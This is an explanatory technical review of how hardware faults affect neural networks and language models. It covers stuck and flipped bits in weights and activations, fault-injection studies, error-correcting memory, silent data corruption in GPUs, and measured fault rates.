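| Whole weight stuck at zero | 0 | −20 |
| Whole weight stuck at the maximum | 255 | +235 |
| First bit stuck at 0 | 20 | none |
| First bit stuck at 1 | 148 | +128 |
| Sixth bit stuck at 0 | 16 | −4 |

A bit stuck at 0 can't do more harm here than zeroing the weight, and often it has no effect because the bit was already 0. This depends on the number format. Many chips use two's complement, which writes −20 as 11101100. If the first bit sticks at 0, the chip reads 01101100, which is +108.

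Salami and colleagues compared bits stuck at 0 with bits stuck at 1 in a simulated chip, using a network with about 1.5 million weights and 16-bit two's complement numbers. They injected faults into the registers, the small stores that hold each number during computation, and took the median of 1,000 trials for each setting. Bits stuck at 1 caused more errors than bits stuck at 0. They attribute this to the registers holding about 6.5 times as many zeros as ones. At that ratio, a bit stuck at 1 is wrong 87% of the time and a bit stuck at 0 only 13%.

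Hong and colleagues found that only flips from 0 to 1 did serious harm in floating-point weights, which adds a second reason. A stuck register is worse than a single damaged weight because it corrupts every number that passes through it.

Whole weights stuck at the maximum may explain how quickly Ning and colleagues' networks failed. They tested three well-known image classifiers on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%:

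| Share of faulty weights | 0% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 64.8% | 34.9% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 11.0% |
| VGG-16 | 93.1% | 45.7% | 21.7% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 92.3% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 10.5% |

About five in six of these faults set a weight to zero, and the rest set it to the maximum. At a fault rate of 8%, 6.7% of the weights were set to zero and only 1.3% to the maximum. Ning and colleagues cite earlier evidence that large increases in weights do severe damage, which suggests that the 1.3% were responsible. Running the test again with each kind of fault alone would show which kind does the damage.

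They may also have reversed the proportions of the two faults. They report that a real memory chip had 9.04% of its cells stuck at low resistance, which sets a weight to its maximum, and 1.75% stuck at high resistance, which sets it to zero. Their experiments use nearly the reverse ratio, with most faults setting weights to zero. If their description of the chip is right, most of its faults push weights to the maximum, and the accuracies above are probably too optimistic.

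Training with simulated faults made ResNet-18 much more tolerant of them. When Ning and colleagues injected random faults at a rate of 8% during training, the network scored 60.8% with 8% of its weights faulty, up from 17.8% without this training. Its score without faults fell from 94.7% to 92.0%. Oh and colleagues similarly improved the fault tolerance of Llama 3 8B by randomly zeroing critical weights during fine-tuning.

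### Do pruned networks tolerate faults worse?

A pruned network has fewer weights to do the same work, so one might expect each further loss to hurt more. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, tested this in August 2026 with a small MNIST network. They removed the smallest 20 to 80% of its weights and retrained it. Then they zeroed a growing random share of the weights that were left, without further training. The table shows accuracy on ordinary images, with the standard deviation over five runs:

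| Pruned beforehand | No faults | 40% of remaining weights zeroed | 80% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.4% | 70.4% ± 31.1 | 11.8% |
| 20% | 98.4% | 80.9% ± 13.8 | 12.2% |
| 40% | 98.3% | 93.6% ± 1.4 | 12.8% |
| 60% | 98.4% | 89.1% ± 7.0 | 11.4% |
| 80% | 98.3% | 72.4% ± 17.0 | 12.5% |

Pruning had no clear effect on fault tolerance. The networks with 40% and 60% of their weights pruned did best at the middle fault rate, but the runs varied so much that this could be chance. The unpruned network's average of 70.4% has a standard error of about 14 points. Segee and Carter's pruned sine network also tolerated the loss of a single weight about as well as the unpruned one.

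Which weights are removed and whether the network is retrained matter far more. With a fifth of its weights left, the network scores 98.3% after pruning and retraining, but 11.8% after random zeroing alone.

The answer also depends on how the two researchers counted faults. They zeroed the same share of the remaining weights in every network, which is a fair comparison if each memory cell has the same chance of failing. But in the network that had lost 80% of its weights to pruning, 40% of the remaining weights is only 8% of the original number. If they had zeroed as many weights in that network as in the unpruned one, it would have lost five times as large a share of its remaining weights and would probably have done worse.

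They also ran the pruning comparison only on networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. This training made the unpruned network less tolerant of zeroed weights at fault rates above 20%. Pruned networks without this training might behave differently, and so might larger ones.

Bit flips could give yet another result, because pruning changes the effect of a flip. If the file still stores the pruned weights, each one consists only of zero bits. Flipping the first exponent bit of a pruned weight gives exactly 2 in both the 16-bit and 32-bit formats. The same flip in an unpruned weight of 0.01 gives 655 in the 16-bit format and about 3 × 10³⁶ in the 32-bit format.

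## Hardware faults in running language models

Most of the networks in those fault tests were image classifiers, which run once per image. A language model runs again for every token it writes, so the damage from a fault also depends on when the fault occurs. Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied this in *Not All Errors Are Equal* using LLMFI, a tool that flips a bit at a chosen place and time while a model answers a question.

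### One flipped bit per answer

The tool splits the model's work into three stages:

1. In the prefill stage, the model reads the prompt. For each token, it saves numbers that its attention heads will need later, in a store called the KV cache.
2. In the first-token stage, it processes the last token of the prompt and picks the first token of its answer.
3. In the decode stage, it adds one token at a time, reading the cache and extending it.

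In the study by Huang and colleagues, a memory fault is a flipped bit in a weight, which stays wrong for the rest of the answer. A computation fault is a flipped bit in an activation the model has just computed, and it happens only once. The researchers placed the faults at random and ran ten trials per question in each setting. The models always picked the most likely next token, so without a fault they gave the same answer every time.

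They tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights), a chat model from DeepSeek (6.9 billion) and Google's Gemma 7B (8.5 billion), all in 16-bit floating point. The table gives their accuracy without faults, in per cent. It also gives the largest loss in points, averaged over the three models, and the fault that caused it. The first nine tests are multiple choice, and in the last four the model writes out its answer.

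| Test | Phi | DeepSeek | Gemma | Largest loss | Bit flipped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.2 | 62.3 | 81.4 | 2.9 | activation, first token |
| BoolQ | 84.0 | 82.1 | 85.0 | 4.2 | activation, first token |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 59.8 | 67.6 | 2.5 | activation, first token |
| OpenBookQA | 80.2 | 66.5 | 81.8 | 2.4 | activation, first token |
| PIQA | 82.8 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 3.3 | activation, first token |
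| TruthfulQA | 52.8 | 51.7 | 83.9 | 2.4 | activation, first token |
| WinoGrande | 70.1 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 2.5 | activation, first token |
| MMMLU | 46.1 | 34.9 | 49.9 | 0.6 | weight, prefill |
| XCOPA | 59.7 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 1.3 | activation, first token |
| GSM8K | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.8 | 2.2 | weight, first token |
| MATH500 | 35.9 | 13.1 | 21.0 | 2.0 | weight, first token |
| HumanEval | 54.3 | 40.8 | 32.2 | 5.0 | weight, first token |
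| MBPP | 44.2 | 31.5 | 33.5 | 2.6 | weight, first token |

MMMLU and XCOPA test languages other than English. Their losses are small partly because the models did poorly on them to begin with.

Averaging the losses within each kind of test shows how the stage and the type of fault interact:

| Stage | Multiple choice, activation | Multiple choice, weight | Written answer, activation | Written answer, weight |
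|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| First token | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Decode | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

In a multiple-choice test, the first token the model generates is its answer, so a fault in the later decode stage doesn't affect the result. An activation flip does the most harm at the first token, when the model is processing only the position that decides the answer. During prefill, the same flip affects one of many positions in the prompt. A wrong weight does more harm during prefill because the model uses it on every token of the prompt.

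For written answers, flipping a weight did more damage than flipping an activation at every stage, since the weight stays wrong for all the tokens that follow. Contrary to this explanation, a weight that went wrong at the first token did more damage on all four tests than one that was already wrong during prefill, but the differences are under one point and may be chance.

### Where the losses come from

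These averages of a few points come largely from a few kinds of bit flip. On BoolQ, Phi scored 62.8% when the flip hit an activation's first exponent bit during prefill, compared with 84.0% without faults. With flips in the other bits, it scored between 80.5% and 92.9%. Since 92.9% is well above the fault-free score, this part of the experiment is probably noisy.

Flipping the first exponent bit, one of sixteen bits, caused a loss of 21.2 points. If flips in the other fifteen did no harm, the average loss across all sixteen would be 1.3 points, which matches the measured loss for randomly chosen bits in the same setting. One bit position could therefore account for nearly all of the average loss.

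Which block the fault was in mattered less. With activation flips at the first token, Phi's accuracy on ARC was 81.3 to 82.2% for faults in any of the first 29 blocks and about 80.3% for faults in the last three. Huang and colleagues suggest that later blocks can partly correct an error, and an error in the last three has few or no blocks after it.

The down projection was the most sensitive part of the last block. Faults there lowered BoolQ accuracy by 7 to 10 points, to 76.8% for Phi, 72.1% for DeepSeek and 74.6% for Gemma. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the projection's shape, because it compresses a long list of activations into a shorter one, which concentrates the error. The order of computation may be another reason, since a wrong number from the last down projection goes straight into the residual stream that the model converts into token scores, while an error earlier in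 the block first passes through other matrices.

Flipping bits directly in the KV cache lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. But in Phi, faults in the cache of layer 9 lowered accuracy to 73.3%, compared with 82.5% for layer 8. If faults fell evenly on Phi's 32 layers, layer 9 alone would cause nearly half of the model's average loss.

The effect of a fault also varied with when it occurred in the answer. Huang and colleagues took one GSM8K problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step from 4 to 64. At most steps the model kept giving the right answer, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suggest that these steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation.

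A larger mixture-of-experts version of Phi lost less accuracy from weight faults. During prefill, a weight flip lowered its score by 0.7 points on ARC and 1.5 on BoolQ, about half to two thirds of the ordinary model's losses. Only 20 to 30% of its experts were active in these tests, and many faults therefore hit unused weights. A fault in the router can do severe damage by sending tokens to the wrong experts, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

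The damage also depends on the number format. Huang and colleagues rank 8-bit and similar integers as the safest, followed by 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many current models use, has eight exponent bits instead of the five in standard 16-bit floating point, so a flipped bit can enlarge a number far more. The losses above could therefore be worse in bfloat16.

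They also flipped two bits of the same weight in Phi during prefill. Averaged over the thirteen tests, accuracy was 65.54% without faults, 63.97% with one flip and 61.92% with two. The loss grew from 1.6 to 3.6 points. Two flips are twice as likely as one to include the first exponent bit, which would explain about 3.1 points of the larger loss. Some pairs also produce values that neither flip could alone. In the earlier example, flipping the first and fourth exponent bits would turn the weight of 0.33 into NaN.

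### Rare collapses in an 8-bit model

Integer weights avoid these enormous values, but a model that uses them can still collapse. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) stored the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, as 8-bit integers and flipped bits at random. The layers they damaged hold about 85 million weights, so their bit error rate of 0.0003 meant about 200,000 flipped bits per trial. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials. In 26 of them (5.2%) it rose above 100, which they counted as a collapse, and in the worst it reached 6,442.

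Liu and Chen then took some of the collapsed models, narrowed down the list of flipped bits and tested the remaining flips one at a time. They found single flips that could cause a collapse alone. The weights they traced all multiply the same activation, number 706. In the layer they show, this activation reaches about 6, while its neighbours mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2.

Flipping the first bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight feeding the same output. The format limits the weight's error to this size, but the activation then multiplies it. An activation of 6 produces an output error 30 times as large as an activation of 0.2 does. This may be why 8-bit storage left no vulnerable weights in Hong and colleagues' digit network but did not fully protect this language model.

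Liu and Chen's defence supports the explanation. They insert an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates a list of numbers without changing its length:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The output is the same apart from rounding, but a suitable rotation Q spreads a large activation over many entries. An activation of 6 spread evenly over 768 entries becomes about 0.22 in each, which is close to the ordinary range. Tests of 1,000 trials with this kind of rotation showed no collapse.

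The earlier formula for hitting a super weight at random also gives a rough count of the critical bits. A collapse rate of 5.2% implies about 178 of them, or one in every 3.8 million bits that Liu and Chen exposed to faults. This estimate assumes that every collapse needs only one flip, but they traced only some of the collapses. If it is roughly right, an experiment that flipped one random bit per trial could easily run for a million trials without a collapse.

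An average over trials can hide this pattern. Suppose a fault lowers accuracy from 84% to 50% in one trial out of twenty and has no effect in the others. The mean is 82.3%, the same as if every trial had lost 1.7 points. A few collapses can instead dominate the mean when the measure is perplexity, as in the earlier example of random removal. In Liu and Chen's 500 trials, the worst one alone adds almost 13 to the mean. They avoid both problems by reporting the share of trials that collapse.

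An attacker can target the harmful bits that random faults rarely hit. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) describes an attack that searched for the most harmful bits in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B. Flipping three of them lowered the model's accuracy from 67.3% to zero.

### What error-correcting memory repairs

Error-correcting memory would repair many of these flips before a model used the weight. It stores extra check bits, each covering a different group of data bits, so the pattern of failed checks identifies the flipped bit.

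A small code shows how this works. Put data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4:

| Check bit | Positions in its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

As in weight nulling, each check bit keeps the number of ones in its group even. If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and their sum is the position to correct.

If bits 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail again, and the memory would wrongly change bit 6. An eighth bit prevents this by checking all the others in the same way. Two flips leave the total number of ones even, so when checks fail and the total is even, the memory reports an error that it can't repair.

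Three flips make the total odd, as one flip does, so the memory treats them as a single flip. For example, if the neighbouring bits 2, 3 and 4 flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the correction flips bit 5, which was correct. Four flips can satisfy every check and go undetected.

The standard scheme, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), works the same way with eight check bits for every 64 data bits, which hold four 16-bit weights. It would correct the single weight flips in Huang and colleagues' main experiment. They acknowledge this for a GPU's main memory but point out that some GPUs and some on-chip memory lack full protection. SECDED would also detect their double flips, because both bits are in the same weight and so in the same 64-bit word. The accuracy of 61.92% therefore applies to hardware without this protection.

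Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied double errors in 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. After a double error, the GPU tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. The A100 and H100 can also stop the program that used the bad address and block that address from further use. These measures limited the effect of double errors in 70.6% of cases. In one failure, an uncontained memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset.

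### Particle strikes that flip neighbouring bits

Error correction works best when flips occur independently. If each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, only about one flipped bit in 14,000 shares its 72-bit word with another flip. But a single high-energy particle can disturb several neighbouring memory cells, and their bits may belong to the same word or the same weight.

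In October 2026, Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, modelled such strikes as bursts. Each strike starts at a random bit and flips m bits in a row, with a probability of

P(m) = m^(−2.2) / 1.49, for m from 1 to 256

| Bits flipped by a strike | Share of strikes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.1% |
| 2 or more | 32.9% |
| 8 or more | 4.9% |
| 32 or more | 0.8% |
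| 128 or more | 0.09% |

A typical strike flips one bit, but three quarters of all flipped bits come from larger bursts. SECDED can repair only one flipped bit per word, so memory designers often spread neighbouring cells over different words. If any four neighbouring cells belong to four different words, SECDED can repair bursts of up to four bits, which by this formula are 91% of strikes.

There is little evidence for the parameters. Ma and Bloom chose the exponent of 2.2 so that a third of strikes would flip several bits. They based that share on a 2010 study, which reported 29.1% and 38.5% for two generations of chips. Those figures came from simulations of SRAM, the fast memory inside chips, but the weights of a large language model mostly sit in a GPU's main memory, which uses a different technology. Ma and Bloom chose the power law itself and the limit of 256 bits for convenience.

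Ma and Bloom tested how much these choices matter for their method, which repairs damaged weights in small 8-bit networks that predict a number. They compared how much damage could accumulate before the prediction error rose by 5%. Their method tolerated 1.16 times as much damage as the error-correcting code SECDED at the assumed share of multi-bit strikes, 1.31 times as much when that share was 40%, and 0.75 times as much when it was 10%. Changing the maximum burst length had almost no effect. The comparison with SECDED therefore depends on the share of multi-bit strikes, which nobody in this work measured for the relevant memory.

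### Faults in the GPU's own calculations

Error-correcting memory can't prevent a GPU from calculating a wrong result and storing it. Engineers call this silent data corruption when no error signal appears. Tung, Huang and colleagues simulated it on a detailed circuit model of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). They placed one permanent fault at a time in the logic and ran 63 small programs, such as additions and matrix multiplications. About 28,000 runs ended in a reported error or a hang, and 25,000 gave wrong results without warning.

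Of about 600 million wrong values in the silent cases, 50.7% had become zero, 48.3% were other ordinary numbers, and 1.0% were infinity or NaN. Software that checks only for infinity and NaN would miss nearly all of these errors.

The test setup contributes to the high share of zeros, so that share is weaker evidence for zeroing as a model of real faults than it seems. The output memory initially held zeros, and many faults stopped the GPU from writing a result there. In a running model, that memory might instead hold numbers from an earlier calculation, which the model would then read.

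Where bits flipped, fewer than 40% of the wrong values had just one wrong bit. The exponent bits flipped least often. Wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every 8th or 16th address, because the GPU handles data in groups. Faults in the control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processors. Huang and colleagues' single random flip therefore probably hits the dangerous exponent bit more often than these faults do and corrupts far fewer activations at once.

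Software can catch some of these errors by repeating a computation and comparing the results. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) runs a fixed text through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy. This detected over 94% of single bit flips and nearly all multiple flips, and slowed the tested models by 1 to 7.7%. Huang and colleagues have the model compute its first token twice and check that the results match. This detected 82% of the computation faults that lowered accuracy and added 3.4% to the time before the first token.

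They also proposed using 8-bit integers in Phi's down projections. This raised accuracy on ARC from 81.8% to 83.0% when a fault occurred, but lowered it from 85.2% to 84.4% without faults. By these numbers, the change would raise overall accuracy only if faults affected more than about 40% of answers.

### How often faults happen

The available rates count different things, and most come from training or from older radiation measurements:

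| Setting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 training, failures of GPU memory | about 71 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per 300,000 GPU-hours |
| Llama 3 training, silent data corruption | about 6 in the same run, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours |
| Gemini training, silent data corruption | one every one to two weeks |
| Meta's machines, silent data corruption | about 1 machine in 1,000 |
| Low Earth orbit | about 10⁻⁶ flips per bit per day |
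| Aircraft at 12 km | about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per hour |

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives the figure for Meta's machines, reports 419 unexpected interruptions during the Llama 3 run, and attributes 17% of them to memory. Tung and colleagues attribute 1.4% of the interruptions to silent corruption and give the interval for Gemini. The counts and GPU-hours in the first two rows follow from those percentages. The last two rows are earlier measurements that Ma and Bloom cite.

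None of these figures gives the rate of wrong weights in a language model that is answering questions. The Llama 3 numbers count events that stopped a training run. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, but this leaves out most single flips, which memory repairs and Delta did not log. The figures also exclude undetected corruption, so the true number of silent errors could be much higher.

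At these rates, memory without error correction would take about 300 days in low Earth orbit, or over 850 years at an altitude of 12 km, to reach the bit error rate of 0.0003 in Liu and Chen's test.

### Zeroing compared with real faults

| | Zeroing test | Flipped bits in stored weights | Fault in GPU logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error in a weight | Equal to the weight's own magnitude | From almost nothing to 65,535 times that, in 16-bit floating point | None in storage; the results go wrong |
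| Number and placement | Often millions or billions, chosen by a rule or at random | One bit, or a run of neighbours | Many results, often at regular intervals |
| Duration | Until the experimenter restores the weights | Until the memory repairs the word or someone reloads the model | One calculation, or every use of a permanently faulty part |
| Detection | Known in advance | SECDED repairs one flip per word and reports two, but can miss more | Sometimes a hang or reported error, otherwise silent |
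| Activations and cached context | Change only because the weights did | The same, though a flip can also hit the cache itself | Hit directly, and wrong results can enter the cache |

Zeroing is a milder test than hardware faults, partly because it can never make a weight larger in magnitude, so it cannot reproduce the flips that seem to cause most of the loss in LLMFI. Even with 8-bit integers, zeroing a weight of 3 steps changes it by 3, while flipping its first bit changes it by 128. Zeroing is also milder because it leaves activations and the cache unchanged, and because the experimenter knows which weights are wrong and can restore them.

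Zeroing weights is a harsher test than a memory fault because it changes more weights. Zeroing 10% of a model with 7 billion weights removes 700 million, whereas a memory fault may affect one. Most single bit flips also change a weight by less than zeroing would, as thirteen of the sixteen did in the earlier example, and error correction repairs most isolated flips. An experimenter can also deliberately remove a super weight, which a random fault in this model would hit about once in 7 billion tries.

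The hardware fault most like pruning is a logic fault that leaves zeros in the GPU's output. The zeros replace whole activations at regular intervals, so removing every sixteenth neuron from a layer would imitate the fault better than zeroing the same number of scattered weights.
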